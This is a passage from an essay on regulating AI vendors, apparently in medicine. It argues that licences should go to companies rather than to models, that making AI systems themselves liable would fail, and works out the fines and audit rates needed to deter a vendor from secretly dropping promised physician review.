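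It therefore matters whether a licence is issued to the model or to the company. According to Dattani, Bressman and colleagues would license the base model. If discipline applied only to that model, a developer could retire it and apply again with a closely related model under a new name. The Cicero bill avoids this by licensing the company, which keeps its disciplinary record when it releases a new version. A public database of sanctions should list both the company and the earlier models from which each system was developed.

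Making the AI itself legally liable would be worse, because a company could give the system $100,000 in assets, keep the profits elsewhere and let the system go bankrupt after the first serious injury. Requiring the system to hold full insurance would protect patients, but the company would pay the premiums, so the system itself would hardly be responsible.

Deterring the company depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose a vendor that handles a million requests a year has promised physician review. Secretly dropping the review would save it about $8.8 million and let through 800 more wrong renewals. If the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the fine has to exceed about $88 million to make this unprofitable, which is more than a small company could pay. Random audits that raised the chance to 50 per cent would reduce the necessary fine to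 about $18 million. Personal liability helps where the company couldn't pay even that, because a prison sentence falls on the manager who signs the false report rather than on the shareholders.
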